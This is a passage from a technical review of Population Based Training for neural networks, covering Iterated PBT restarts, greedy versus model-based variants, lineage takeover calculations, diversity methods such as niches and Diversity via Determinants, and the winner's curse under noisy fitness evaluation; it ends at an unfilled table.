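A restart can happen when the smoothed best score has failed to improve for three comparisons in a row, or when the score has risen by less than one standard deviation over the last 15 comparisons. The program calculates the standard deviation from all the best scores since the previous restart, so the threshold adapts to the task. If every phase lasted exactly 15 comparisons, the first three would take 15, 30 and 60 per cent of the budget, so the run would end during the third.

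At a restart, half the workers get random hyperparameters. The other half get values from a statistical model of earlier phases, which rates each starting setting by the best score that any of its descendants later reached. That score is a longer-term measure than the gain over one interval. A restart also lets the learning rate rise again after selection has driven it down, because workers with higher rates don't have to compete against workers whose weights have already settled at a low rate.

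Chebykin and colleagues tested Iterated PBT on four image-classification and four simulated-robot tasks, with a budget equal to eight full training runs. They compared it with the older PBT variants and with random search, ASHA and SMAC3, a software package that chooses settings with a statistical model and many short trial runs. The last three cannot change hyperparameters during a run, so the researchers also let them search over learning-rate schedules that decay and restart. Iterated PBT beat all three, with corrected p-values of 0.0006 or lower.

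In tests on four of the tasks, keeping the interval constant after each restart gave substantially worse results than doubling it, and lengthening it by a fixed amount was also worse. A first interval of 3 per cent did more harm than one of 0.5 per cent, because the program can lengthen an interval that is too short but cannot shorten one that is too long. The older variants needed different intervals for different tasks, doing best with 10 or 33.3 per cent of the run on Humanoid and 1 or 3.3 per cent on Hopper.

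There is little evidence on which of the three remedies works best. Doulazmi and colleagues left out FIRE PBT because it had no public code and would have taken a lot of resources to reproduce. Chebykin and colleagues wrote their own version of FIRE PBT but left out Multiple-Frequencies PBT because eight workers are too few to divide into useful groups.

### The 2025 comparison

*To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) compares PBT, FIRE PBT, PB2, PB2-Mix and BG-PBT without its architecture search. *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning* (Chebykin, 2026) gives a full account of the experiments. The main part of them took about 900 days of processor time, and most populations had 22 workers.

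The comparison began with two toy problems in which a network with a single weight θ has fitness 1.2 − θ² and trains faster when a hyperparameter h is lower. In the plain version, the best strategy is to reduce h to zero as fast as possible. All the variants solved this version, and those that choose settings with a statistical model were quickest.

The other version penalises departures from a steady decline in h. The training loss is proportional to max(2 − h − 0.2p, 0)·θ², where p is the total departure so far. Dropping h to zero at once speeds up the first steps, but p then grows, and training stops when it reaches 10. PB2 and BG-PBT dropped h this way and finished with poor scores. PBT, which could not lower h as quickly, did better, and FIRE PBT did best.

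The same pattern appeared when the variants tuned the learning rate of an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. BG-PBT cut the rate fastest and was ahead after about 5,000 training steps. PB2 was ahead after about 10,000, and PBT later overtook PB2. FIRE PBT finished best after the worst start. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

Reinforcement learning gave different results, as this table of the main findings shows.

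| Task | Hyperparameters tuned | Best final result |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Learning rate only | FIRE PBT |
| CIFAR-100 | Five | FIRE PBT |
| Tiny ImageNet | Five | No clear winner |
| Hopper, 100 comparisons | Nine | BG-PBT |
| Humanoid, 100 comparisons | Nine | PB2-Mix |
| Pusher and Walker | Nine | PB2-Mix |

The ranking also depended on the number of workers and hyperparameters. With eight workers, FIRE PBT and PBT did not beat the model-based variants even on image classification, but with 22 or 50, FIRE PBT was significantly better there than all the others. On Tiny ImageNet, it did best when only the learning rate was tuned, but not when five hyperparameters were. FIRE PBT also needs about ten times as many evaluations as the other variants, which made it noticeably slower on the simulated-robot tasks.

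Chebykin varied the number of comparisons in a run from 3 to 100 without changing the amount of training. On the image tasks, the model-based variants did well with only three comparisons and tended to get worse with more. PBT and FIRE PBT improved greatly from 3 comparisons to 10, because finding a good learning rate through random changes takes several rounds. PBT then declined at 30 and FIRE PBT at 100. Earlier papers had used from 20 to 200 comparisons without discussing the choice, which may help explain why each new variant seemed better than the last.

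### Why a better search can be greedier

The comparison also revealed a flaw in the reasoning behind PB2, which seeks the largest gain in each interval because the gains add up to the final fitness. Choosing a whole schedule to maximise their sum gives the best final network, but PB2 chooses settings for one interval at a time. When it chooses the settings for interval t, the network's fitness after the previous interval, Fₜ₋₁, is already fixed. Maximising the gain Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ is then the same as maximising Fₜ, the network's fitness when workers are next compared.

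In the invented example, the low rate reduces the loss by 0.137 over the first 20 steps, while the high rate reduces it by only 0.023. Over all 400 steps, the low rate reduces the loss by 0.195. Keeping the high rate until the last 20 steps and then switching to the low rate reduces it by 0.256, and more than half of that reduction comes in those last steps. A method that chooses the rate with the largest reduction in each interval starts with the low rate and never gets the larger total.

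PB2's mathematical guarantee still holds, but Chebykin and colleagues show that it guarantees results approaching those of the greediest schedule, which need not be the best. The bandit theory behind it suits problems like adjusting a thermostat, where today's choice does not limit tomorrow's results. A better model of the next interval can therefore make the final network worse. PBT's random perturbations serve the same short-term goal less effectively, which was an advantage on the image tasks.

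Real populations are not perfectly greedy, however. A worker that is not the best at one comparison can survive and lead at the next.

### When greedy selection is an advantage

Greedy selection works well when quick gains do not hinder later ones, as in the plain toy problem, or when training will soon stop. Someone who could train for only 5,000 steps on Fashion-MNIST should have chosen BG-PBT, even though it did badly over the full 50,000.

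Chebykin concludes that greedy selection also helped on the reinforcement-learning tasks, since the model-based variants usually won there. But those variants are greedier and also better at searching among many hyperparameters, and the simulated-robot runs tuned nine of them. The better search alone could explain the result.

This conclusion also seems to conflict with the long runs of Doulazmi and colleagues, in which PBT and PB2 fell behind random search on similar tasks. Training length probably explains much of the difference, because the runs in the 2025 comparison lasted 150 million steps and PBT's worst shortfalls appeared only after a billion. The range of learning rates may matter too. In the 2025 comparison, the rate on the simulated-robot tasks was limited to between 0.0001 and 0.001, so even the greediest method could not cut it by more than a factor of ten. On the image tasks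 with five hyperparameters, it could fall by a factor of a million.

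## How quickly does one lineage take over, and what is lost?

Standard PBT can lose lineages but never adds new ones, so a long enough run ends in takeover, when every worker descends from the same initial network. Greedy selection speeds this up, but takeover would happen even if all workers performed equally well.

### Takeover by chance

In a hypothetical population of 20 equally good workers, chance alone determines the ranking at each comparison. Each of the bottom four copies a worker drawn at random from the top four, so four lineages die out in the first round. After that, a lineage with only one worker is the most likely to die out, because it ends as soon as that worker ranks in the bottom four. A lineage that has grown by luck is safer because it has more workers.

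The time to takeover is easiest to estimate by tracing workers' ancestry backwards. Twenty workers form 190 pairs. After a round, each of the four copies shares a parent with its source, giving four pairs with a common parent. The copies also form six pairs among themselves, each with a one in four chance of sharing a source, which adds 1.5 pairs on average. Two randomly chosen workers therefore share a parent in a given round with probability 5.5/190, or about 2.9 per cent, and their lines of descent meet about 35 rounds back on average.

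With k separate lines of descent there are k(k−1)/2 pairs that could meet, so the average wait for the next meeting is 34.5 rounds divided by that number. Adding up the waits from 20 lines down to one gives

34.5 × 2 × (1 − 1/20) ≈ 66 rounds

for the whole population. Population geneticists call this the coalescent approximation. It ignores rounds in which several lines meet at once, which matters only at the start.

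Most lineages die out early. Five or six of the 20 founders would typically have descendants left after ten rounds, and three or four after 20 rounds. The last two lineages then coexist for about 35 rounds on average, which is more than half the time it takes one lineage to take over.

### Takeover by the best lineage

Now suppose one initial worker and all its descendants always rank highest. In the first round, this worker is one of four possible sources for four copies, so on average it gains one copy. Its lineage then holds two of the top four places and gains two more workers. Once it holds all four places, it gains four workers every round. If it gains the expected number each round, the lineage grows from 1 worker to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and then 20, so it takes over in six rounds instead of 66. There is a 32 per cent chance that no worker copies the best one in the first round, which would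 delay the takeover.

If m of N workers copy in each round, the same approximation gives 2(N−1)²/(3m−1) rounds for one lineage to take over by chance. The table compares the two cases.

| Workers | Replaced per round | Rounds to takeover by chance | Rounds if one lineage always ranks highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 32 | 5 |
| 20 | 2 | 144 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 66 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | 31 | 5 |
| 40 | 8 | 132 | 7 |
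| 80 | 16 | 266 | 8 |

Doubling the population while replacing the same fraction of workers doubles the time a lineage takes to take over by chance, but adds only one round if the same lineage always leads. Replacing fewer workers slows the takeover in both cases. Real runs fall somewhere between the two, because a lineage may lead for a while and then lose its advantage.

The selection interval determines how much training these rounds take. In the populations of Doulazmi and colleagues, the bottom eight of 32 agents copied the top eight, so one lineage would take over in about 84 rounds by chance, or in six if it always led. With selection every million steps, that is 84 million or 6 million steps, both early in a run of a billion. With selection every 50 million steps, a lineage that always led would take over after 300 million steps, but takeover by chance would require over four billion,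 far longer than the run.

### What the 2017 family trees show

Jaderberg and colleagues found that several large families survived for a long time in their image-generation and Atari trees. They take this as a sign that PBT explored multiple promising solutions before settling on one founder's lineage.

In the image-generation populations, the surviving founder need not have been better than the others, because chance alone could have eliminated the rest. These populations had 45 workers and about 200 rounds of selection. Under truncation at 20 per cent, chance would take about 149 rounds on average to leave one lineage, and would do so within 200 rounds in roughly four runs out of five. Scores and learning rates also stayed roughly constant in the second half of training, so the workers may have been nearly equal for about 100 rounds. The long coexistence of large families is weak evidence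 of a useful search, because chance would produce it too.

The Atari runs lasted 250 million agent steps, enough for 25 to 250 rounds of selection at the intervals used in the paper. By chance alone, one lineage would take over in about 32 rounds with ten workers and 266 with 80. A single surviving founder would therefore be better evidence of real differences between workers in a population of 80 than in one of ten, although those differences could have come from a lucky discovery early in training.

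The trees also differ in how workers compared with their parents. In the image-generation run, almost every worker improved on its parent, while in the Atari run, some scored far below their parents even late in training. Replacing a worker that has collapsed in this way with a copy of a better-performing relative is useful, and this loses little diversity if the collapsed worker would not have led to further improvement.

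### How many workers are enough?

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested the effect of population size on four Atari games. The table shows PBT's gain over random search with the same number of workers, calculated from their published scores.

| Game | 10 workers | 20 workers | 40 workers | 80 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +41% | +47% |
| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +12% | +26% |
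| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +32% | +38% |
| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +7% | +6% |
| Average | −1% | +21% | +23% | +29% |

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" reports that populations of ten or fewer tend to give poorer and more variable results, because PBT is greedy and can get stuck when there are too few workers to maintain diversity. Populations of 20 to 40 workers were enough for consistent gains, and larger ones brought diminishing returns.

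The gain from using 20 workers instead of 10 fits this explanation but does not prove it. A larger population also tries more mutations, which could help even if the number of surviving lineages made no difference.

### Later measurements

Some more recent evidence comes from related methods that also copy and alter members of a population. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), each new language-model agent inherits a mutated version of an existing agent's prompt instead of its weights. In one market condition, which pushed the population towards shorter and less accurate answers, the final population descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs, compared with none of ten in a neutral condition. Selection clearly sped up takeover here, and the lineage that took over was not the one with the most accurate answers.

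*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures behaviour in a setup much closer to PBT. Eight agents kept the same hyperparameters throughout, and the worst fifth regularly copied the weights of the best fifth. This method produced the least diverse behaviour of three population methods on six of eleven tasks. It still had the best overall score of four reinforcement-learning methods in eight of eighteen settings, more than any of the other three.

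The reported agent in that study was the average of all eight workers' weights. Averaging usually works only if the networks are fairly similar, so copying may have helped by keeping the workers similar. The result shows that low diversity and good performance can coexist, but not that low diversity caused the good performance.

### Four kinds of diversity

A population can lose one kind of diversity and keep another. For example, just after an exploit and explore step, the copy has the same ancestry, weights and behaviour as its source and differs only in its hyperparameters.

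| Kind | What to measure | What an exploit step does | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | Number of surviving founders | Ends a lineage if the replaced worker was its last member | A new network, or an old checkpoint from a lost lineage |
| Weights | Distances between workers' weights | Makes two workers identical | Further training, which often keeps relatives close together |
| Hyperparameters | Range of settings in use | Removes the replaced worker's settings | Mutation |
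| Behaviour | Differences in output on the same inputs | Makes two workers act alike | Training that leads to a different solution |

Mutation easily restores hyperparameter diversity. The 45 image-generation workers began with nine combinations of learning rates, five workers to each. When one founder's lineage takes over, the lineages that began with the other eight combinations disappear, but each mutation doubles or halves a rate, so one step can turn 0.0001 back into 0.0002. In Xu and colleagues' language-model run, all eight workers started with the same reinforcement-learning objective, but six finished with one objective and two with another.

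Mutating an agent's hyperparameters does not necessarily bring back lost behaviour, because it changes how the weights will train next and leaves their current behaviour as it is. For example, if every agent has learned to run on one leg, raising one agent's learning rate may only make it fall over more often.

Workers with different weights can behave identically. For example, reordering a network's hidden units, together with their connections, changes its list of weights but not its output. Workers from separate founders may also arrive at the same solution, while two close relatives can behave differently if one has learned something new. Counting founders is therefore a poor substitute for comparing what the workers do.

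### When takeover does harm

Takeover is harmless if the lost lineages would have led to the same result. This seems to be roughly true of image classifiers, since networks trained from new starting weights on PBT's schedules did as well as the originals. Takeover also matters less if all the workers start from the same trained model, as in the language-model experiments of Xu and colleagues, because the lineages differ little at the start. Near the end of a run, there may be no time left to use an alternative anyway.

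Early convergence on one lineage can accompany very good results. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes software agents that improve by diagnosing failures across the whole population. In all three runs, the lineage that produced the best agents was in place by the second generation. Three of the best agents had parents that scored below the population median, and the paper concludes that the method does not rely on a diverse population. This evidence applies only loosely to PBT, because these agents improve through diagnosis rather than gradient descent.

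Takeover does harm when the surviving lineage has reached a solution that is hard to leave and a lost lineage could have done better. Running on one leg in Humanoid is such a solution. A lineage that has begun to learn a better gait can help only if it survives until it catches up. In the 20-worker illustration, a given founder has only about a one in six chance of having descendants after 20 rounds, even when its scores are no worse than any other worker's. A slow starter has a much lower chance, because selection acts against it from the first comparison.

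The most direct evidence of this harm comes from Doulazmi and colleagues, who saw what they call diversity collapse on some simulated-robot tasks when agents copied only weights. In team games, a lack of diversity may also leave agents unable to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

### Larger populations and niches

DeepMind and Waymo encountered PBT's bias against slow starters while training a network to draw boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The network had to find more than 99 per cent of them with as few false detections as possible. Chen (2019) calls the slow starters "late-bloomers" in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars*.

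A larger population gives such networks a better chance of surviving long enough to catch up. It offers little protection against a lineage that always leads, as the takeover table shows. It also uses more computation and does not always help, as the Humanoid runs with 64 agents showed.

Chen's team also divided the population into niches, sub-populations whose networks competed only with each other. Suppose 20 workers form four niches of five, and in each round the worst worker in each niche copies the best. If rankings were random, one lineage would take over a niche in about 16 rounds. If the same worker always ranked best, its lineage would take over in four. Takeover within a niche is faster than in the undivided population, but at least four lineages always survive. However, a useful discovery cannot spread to the other niches, so Multiple-Frequencies PBT allows some migration between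 its sub-populations.

The team also tried fitness sharing, which gives unusual networks an advantage in the ranking. In the classic version, the program divides a candidate's score by the number of candidates similar to it. Five nearly identical workers scoring 90 would each count as 18, while a unique worker scoring 40 would still count as 40. This preserves variety, but it can also protect a poorly performing worker just because it is unusual.

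The networks trained with PBT produced 24 per cent fewer false positives than a hand-tuned equivalent while finding almost all the road users. Networks trained with hyperparameter schedules found by PBT also outperformed Waymo's previous network, using half the training time and resources. Chen does not compare runs with and without niches or fitness sharing, so it is unclear how much either contributed. Selection required evaluating every network every 15 minutes, and the team spread this work across hundreds of machines.

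### Copying less often

Under the t-test rule of 2017, a worker copies another only when the other is clearly better. Equally good workers therefore usually don't copy each other, whereas under truncation they do. At the 5 per cent level, a worker compared with an equally good one has about a 2.5 per cent chance of copying it by mistake, so 20 workers would make about one such copy every two rounds. By the coalescent approximation, one lineage takes over after (N−1)² single random copies. For 20 workers that is 361 copies, or more than 700 rounds, compared with 66 rounds under truncation.

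Xu and colleagues restrict copying for the same purpose, because they found that replacing weights too often reduces diversity. In their method, a worker copies another only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best worker by a minimum gap. The gap is the standard deviation of the population's scores or 5 per cent of the best score, whichever is larger. If the best worker scores 80 and the standard deviation is 1, a bottom-quarter worker on 75 copies a stronger one, while one on 77 keeps its weights and only changes its hyperparameters.

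One lineage may still take over despite these thresholds. If copying were random, takeover would require an average of 49 replacements with eight workers and 225 with 16. One run with eight workers had 82 replacements, and one with 16 had 180. The larger population reached a higher best test score, 80.96 per cent compared with 79.36, but it used twice the computation and there was only one run of each size.

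Xu and colleagues also let a worker copy an earlier checkpoint from any worker if that checkpoint's score matches or beats the current best. This could bring back a lineage that had died out after scoring well, but not one that would have scored well only with more training. Iterated PBT instead adds alternatives by introducing random weights at each restart.

### Rewarding different behaviour

None of these measures ensures that the surviving workers behave differently. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, reward behavioural diversity directly with a method called Diversity via Determinants (DvD). It presents all the agents with the same situations and lists the actions each would take. If φᵢ is the list for agent i, the similarity between two agents is

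k(φᵢ, φⱼ) = exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2l²)

where l sets how fast similarity falls as their actions diverge. It is 1 for identical behaviour and close to 0 for very different behaviour. The program puts all these similarities in a table K and trains the whole population of M agents to maximise

J = Σᵢ E[Rᵢ] + λ det(K)

where E[Rᵢ] is agent i's expected reward and λ is the weight on diversity. The determinant, det(K), measures the volume that the agents' behaviours span. For two agents with similarity s it is 1 − s², so it rises from 0.19 to 0.75 as s falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If any two agents in a population behave identically, the determinant is zero, however different the others are.

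Unlike the determinant, the average distance between agents can rise when one agent becomes a copy of another. In one example from the paper, two actions describe each agent, and five behaviours are equally good: [−1,−1], [−1,1], [1,−1], [1,1] and [0,0]. The distances between all pairs add up to 19.3. Replacing [0,0] with a second copy of [1,1] raises the sum to 20.5 but reduces the determinant to zero, so maximising distance would favour the duplicate.

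Parker-Holder and colleagues prove that the objective can find several different best solutions without sacrificing reward. The proof covers a finite problem with at least M distinct best policies, where every other policy earns less by more than some amount Δ. Because the determinant always lies between 0 and 1, making one agent worse lowers reward by more than Δ and adds at most λ through the determinant. If λ is smaller than Δ, the change lowers the objective, so the population scores highest when it contains M different best policies.

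In practice nobody knows Δ, and it may be tiny if some policies are almost as good as the best. The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If λ is too small, the agents may all end up alike, and if it is too large, they give up good behaviour to be different. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the DvD objective with a weight of 1 − λ on the rewards, which makes the trade-off explicit.

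DvD treats λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 as the two options in a bandit problem and chooses between them during training. An option counts as successful if reward rises after its use, and DvD tends to choose the option with the better record. This worked better than keeping λ at 0.5 in all five environments tested. The rule is still greedy because it scores diversity by the next change in reward, and the benefit of an alternative may come much later.

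DvD's clearest success was on a task in which a wall separates an agent from its goal. Heading straight for the goal earns about −800, while going around the wall scores worse at first but eventually better than −600. With five agents, DvD solved the task in all ten runs. Neither a version without a diversity reward nor an older method that rewards average distance got past the wall.

In other tests, simulated animals could earn reward by running either forwards or backwards. Three agents trained with DvD learned both. On the Cheetah version, five agents did worse than three, possibly because there were only two useful behaviours to find. On four ordinary control tasks, where diversity was less useful, DvD earned nearly as much reward as training for reward alone, while the distance-based method failed to learn.

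Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained five agents on Humanoid for a million steps, with seven runs per method. The median best score was 6,091 with DvD, 5,727 for a single agent and 5,654 for five agents without a diversity reward. Standing still earns about 5,000, so the agents trained with DvD had learned to move forwards. The differences were statistically significant but modest, and DvD generally took longer to run.

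DvD has no exploit step, so these results do not show how well its diversity reward would work in PBT. Copying one worker's weights to another would make their behaviour identical and reduce the determinant to zero. A combined method would have to give copies time to diverge, or measure diversity between lineages instead of between workers.

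## What happens when fitness is measured with noise?

Even a population of equally good workers produces a ranking, because every score depends partly on chance. An agent may happen to play ten easy episodes, or a language model may guess a few answers correctly. If another worker copies one that ranked high through this measurement luck, it receives weights that are no better than average, and its own score will tend to be average too.

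A worker can also be lucky during training, which is learning luck. If an agent stumbles on a hidden goal early in a run, gradient descent strengthens the actions that led there, so the agent's weights really do improve, and a copy inherits the improvement. Jaderberg and colleagues counted the spread of learning luck as one of the two main benefits of PBT on DeepMind Lab.

Telling learning luck from measurement luck takes a second evaluation of the same weights, because a lead will usually persist if it came from learning luck and disappear if it came from measurement luck. When a worker is copied because measurement luck inflated its score, the selection term in the Price equation rises, and the second term falls by about the same amount at the next evaluation.

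### Why the best score is too high

Suppose N workers all have a true performance of m, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error. The standard error σ is the typical size of that error. Worker i then scores m + σzᵢ, where zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest of the N draws is below z only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(z)ᴺ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the highest draw, and its average is

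e_N = ∫ z N φ(z) Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density. The best score therefore exceeds the true performance by e_N standard errors on average. This is 0.56 for two workers, 1.42 for eight, 1.87 for 20 and 2.43 for 80. Each score is unbiased on its own, and the excess comes entirely from picking the highest.

This is the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses it for organisations that choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed on average. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume normally distributed errors. Let A be the worker with the highest score and B the worker that is truly best. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true performance is no higher than B's, so A's score minus its true performance is at least B's score minus its true performance.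 If the scores are unbiased, the difference for B averages zero, so A's score is on average at least as high as its true performance.

The curse weakens when the workers differ in true fitness, because the best one is then more likely to win. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options. If their true values are one standard error apart, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard errors, and the best option wins 73 per cent of the time. If they are two standard errors apart, the excess falls to 0.21 and the best option wins 92 per cent of the time. The 2006 paper had given much smaller excesses, such as 0.22 in the first case, because of a simulation error.

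### How much of a lead is real

Now suppose the workers' true performances vary with standard deviation s, and the errors are independent of them. The variance of the scores is s² + σ². The covariance between true performance and score is s², because the errors contribute nothing to it. If both are normal, the expected real share of a worker's lead over the population average is the covariance divided by the variance of the scores:

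s² / (s² + σ²)

When true ability and measurement error vary equally among workers, on average half of a worker's measured lead over the mean is real. If σ is the standard deviation of true ability, the best scorer of eight workers would score about 2.0σ above the mean, but its true ability would be about 1.0σ above it. Breeders use the same ratio, called heritability, to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring.

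In the ten-worker example, the scores run from 50 to 68, with a variance of 33. If each score is the average of ten episodes whose rewards have a standard deviation of 10, the error variance is 100/10 = 10. The remaining 23 comes from real differences between workers, so about 70 per cent of each lead is real. One round of copying raises the average measured score by 3.2 points, but the expected improvement in the workers is about 2.2.

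### A worked case from language-model training

The language-model experiments of Xu and colleagues provide realistic numbers for an illustration. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, they scored each worker on 229 validation tasks, with two attempts at each. If every attempt has an independent 78 per cent chance of success, the standard error of a worker's accuracy is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 458) ≈ 0.019

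or 1.9 percentage points. Eight equally good workers would then differ by 2 × 1.42 × 1.94 ≈ 5.5 points from best to worst, on average. The minimum gap for replacing a worker is 5 per cent of the best score, or 3.9 points at 78 per cent. Chance alone could therefore often make a worker discard its weights.

This calculation overstates the noise because all the workers face the same tasks. A task that every worker always solves, or that none ever solves, doesn't affect the ranking. The noise in the comparison comes from tasks that a worker sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Smith and Winkler make the general point that the curse is smaller when the errors in different estimates are positively correlated.

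The table shows how much the size of the error matters for eight equal workers. It accounts for chance also raising the best score, which brings the minimum gap to about 4.0 points.

| Standard error | Average gap from best to worst | Chance that the lowest worker exceeds the minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 points | 5.5 points | 82% |
| 1.4 points | 4.0 points | 47% |
| 1.0 point | 2.8 points | 9% |

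The published test scores suggest that the last row may be closest to the truth. In the final fifth of the main run, the eight workers were tested about 130 times in total, each time on 998 puzzles, and their accuracy averaged 77.6 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of each score would be 1.3 points, and the highest of 130 scores would be about 81 per cent. But the highest test score in the whole run was 79.4 per cent, so the standard error was probably about half of 1.3 points. The same reduction on the validation tasks would give a standard error of about 1.0 point. This estimate is rough because the validation tasks may have a different mix of difficulties.

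The same run shows why noise becomes a bigger problem as selection succeeds. Among eight independent learners, those with the highest and lowest validation averages differed by 5.0 points on the test set. This implies a standard deviation in true performance of about 1.7 points, so with a 1.4-point error, about 60 per cent of a lead would be real. In the population that copied weights, the difference was only 1.1 points, and about 7 per cent of a lead would be real. The 7 per cent figure is probably too low because the averages cover 13 hours and hide brief differences, such as a worker whose training has just collapsed. Even so, once copying has made the workers similar, most of an ordinary lead is probably luck.

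### What happens over many rounds

Noise can cause a better worker to copy a worse one. If one worker is truly 2 points better than another and each score has a 1.4-point error, the better worker will score lower about 16 per cent of the time. Under a binary tournament, it would then replace its weights with the worse worker's. Under truncation, this mistake requires a larger error, because the better worker must rank near the bottom and the worse one near the top.

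A copy between equal workers causes no immediate loss of performance, but it can eliminate a lineage. Truncation fixes the number of copies per round, so noise affects which lineage takes over without adding copies, whereas under a minimum-gap rule noise adds copies. Takeover by chance among eight workers needs about 49 replacements. If only the lowest worker could copy in each round, those replacements would take about 60 rounds with a 1.9-point error and more than 500 with a 1.0-point error. In both cases the population would lose its other lineages without improving.

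The best recorded score also becomes more inflated as evaluations accumulate. Suppose 20 equal workers learn nothing over 100 rounds. The best score in the first round is 1.87 standard errors too high on average, and the best of all 2,000 scores is about 3.4 too high. A graph of the best score so far would rise throughout the run. This inflation doesn't build up in the weights, because each new evaluation has a new error.

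If every evaluation uses the same tasks or starting positions, a worker may learn something that helps only on those tasks, and its copies inherit it. For example, repeated selection on 229 fixed puzzles can favour workers that suit those puzzles. Changing the tasks each round would reduce this risk, and giving every worker the same new tasks would keep the comparison fair. Giving workers the same tasks each round is harder when they train asynchronously, because their evaluations happen at different times.

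### Testing the difference before copying

Welch's t-test, one of the copying rules from 2017, prevents most copies between equal workers, but with ten episodes per worker it also misses many real differences. Suppose episode rewards again have a standard deviation of 10 points. If another worker is truly 5 points better, the test detects the difference only about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 56 per cent for a 10-point difference. Detecting the 5-point difference 80 per cent of the time would take about 64 episodes per worker.

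Missing a real difference usually just delays copying, since the worker can try again. If every worker it is compared with is better by the same margin, it has a better than even chance of copying one within four rounds. When a worker's training has collapsed, the gap is so large that ten episodes are plenty to detect it. Low statistical power matters most late in training, when the remaining improvements are small.

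### More evaluation and larger gaps

More evaluation reduces both wrong copies and missed differences, but the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Halving a 1.4-point error would take four times as many attempts. Xu and colleagues kept their validation runs small to avoid taking too much computation from training. Extra attempts at the same tasks make the comparison more precise, while extra tasks also make selection less likely to favour a worker suited to only a few of them.

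Re-evaluating only the worker about to be replaced and the one it is about to copy would take less compute. Most workers in a round are neither replaced nor copied, so they don't need precise scores.

Requiring a minimum gap in fitness before one worker copies another takes no extra computation. *Sample Factory* (2020), a system for training agents in 3D games, required a very large gap in a population of eight. A worker copied the best agent only if the worker's win rate was less than half the best agent's. If the best agent won 60 per cent of its matches, a worker winning 35 per cent would keep its weights. This rule replaces the weights of failing workers but does little to spread small improvements.

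Xu and colleagues use a smaller gap, but its 5 per cent minimum doesn't adjust to the number of validation tasks. With 57 tasks instead of 229, the error would be twice as large.

### Correcting and repeating the scores

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate towards a prior expectation, and moves noisier estimates further. In PBT, the prior could be the population average. If all scores are equally noisy, the correction makes the best score more realistic but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when some workers have been evaluated less than others.

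For example, suppose the population average is 60, true performance has a standard deviation of 5 across workers, and each worker's episode rewards have a standard deviation of 10. One worker averages 72 over two episodes, and another averages 68 over ten. On average, one third of the first worker's lead over the population average reflects true performance, compared with about 71 per cent of the second's. Counting only those shares gives corrected scores of 64 and 65.7, so the second worker ranks higher.

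Ben-Haim objects that the correction requires probability distributions that a decision-maker may not have. This objection is weaker for PBT because a population produces many scores, which can be used to estimate the spread. Early in training, though, a few collapsed workers can make a normal distribution a poor description of the scores.

The 2017 algorithm evaluates a worker again after it copies another worker's weights and changes its hyperparameters. The new hyperparameters haven't affected the weights yet, so this is a second measurement of the source's weights. The algorithm records the new score only for the copy. The copy therefore doesn't inherit the source's lucky score, but the source keeps that score until its own next evaluation, and other workers may copy it in the meantime. Averaging the two scores would halve the excess due to luck.

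### The danger of old record scores

Choosing sources from the best scores in the whole run makes the winner's curse worse. In Xu and colleagues' method, the candidates for copying are the three best current workers and up to ten earlier checkpoints that match or beat the current best score. If a hundred earlier scores came from equally good workers, the highest ten would average about 1.7 standard errors too high, compared with 0.9 for the three best of eight current workers.

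With a 1.4-point error, that is an excess of about 2.4 points. An old checkpoint could therefore match the current best even though the population has improved by 2 points since, and a worker that copied it would lose that progress. Old checkpoints are still useful if the whole population has collapsed, since they may be the only good weights left. Re-evaluating a checkpoint before copying it would keep this benefit and remove much of the risk.

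### Keeping a separate test set

A separate test set gives an unbiased score for the final network, though it does not prevent wrong copies during training. In the translation experiment of Jaderberg and colleagues, PBT raised BLEU by 0.52 points on the validation set used for selection, from 23.71 to 24.23, but by only 0.35 on the test set. The winner's curse may explain the smaller gain, but the gains could also have differed because the two sets contain different sentences.

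The image generators showed no such drop. PBT raised the score used for selection by 0.41 and the separately reported Inception score by 0.44. The two scores are on different scales, so the comparison is only approximate, but it gives no sign that PBT had selected for noise.

A test set loses this protection if researchers use it to choose the winner. On Enigmata, the highest single test score of any worker was 79.4 per cent, while the worker with the best validation average had an average test score of 78.1. The second figure is a better guide to how a chosen network will perform. Xu and colleagues used the highest single scores to compare populations of eight and 16 workers. The larger population had about twice as many chances of a lucky high score, but this would explain at most about a quarter of a point of the observed 1.6-point difference.

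### Settings that work for only some seeds

Learning luck causes a different problem when researchers reuse the hyperparameters. The lucky behaviour is in the weights, so a new network trained with the same hyperparameters may not discover it. Researchers can test for this by retraining with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance events in a run.

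*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) compares several tuning methods, including PB2 and random search, on small control tasks. Each method had a budget of ten full training runs and scored settings by their average result over one, three, five or ten seeds. The researchers then trained agents with the chosen settings on new seeds. The results below are averages over five tuning runs, and lower numbers are better.

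| Task | Tuning seeds | PB2, tuning seeds | PB2, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
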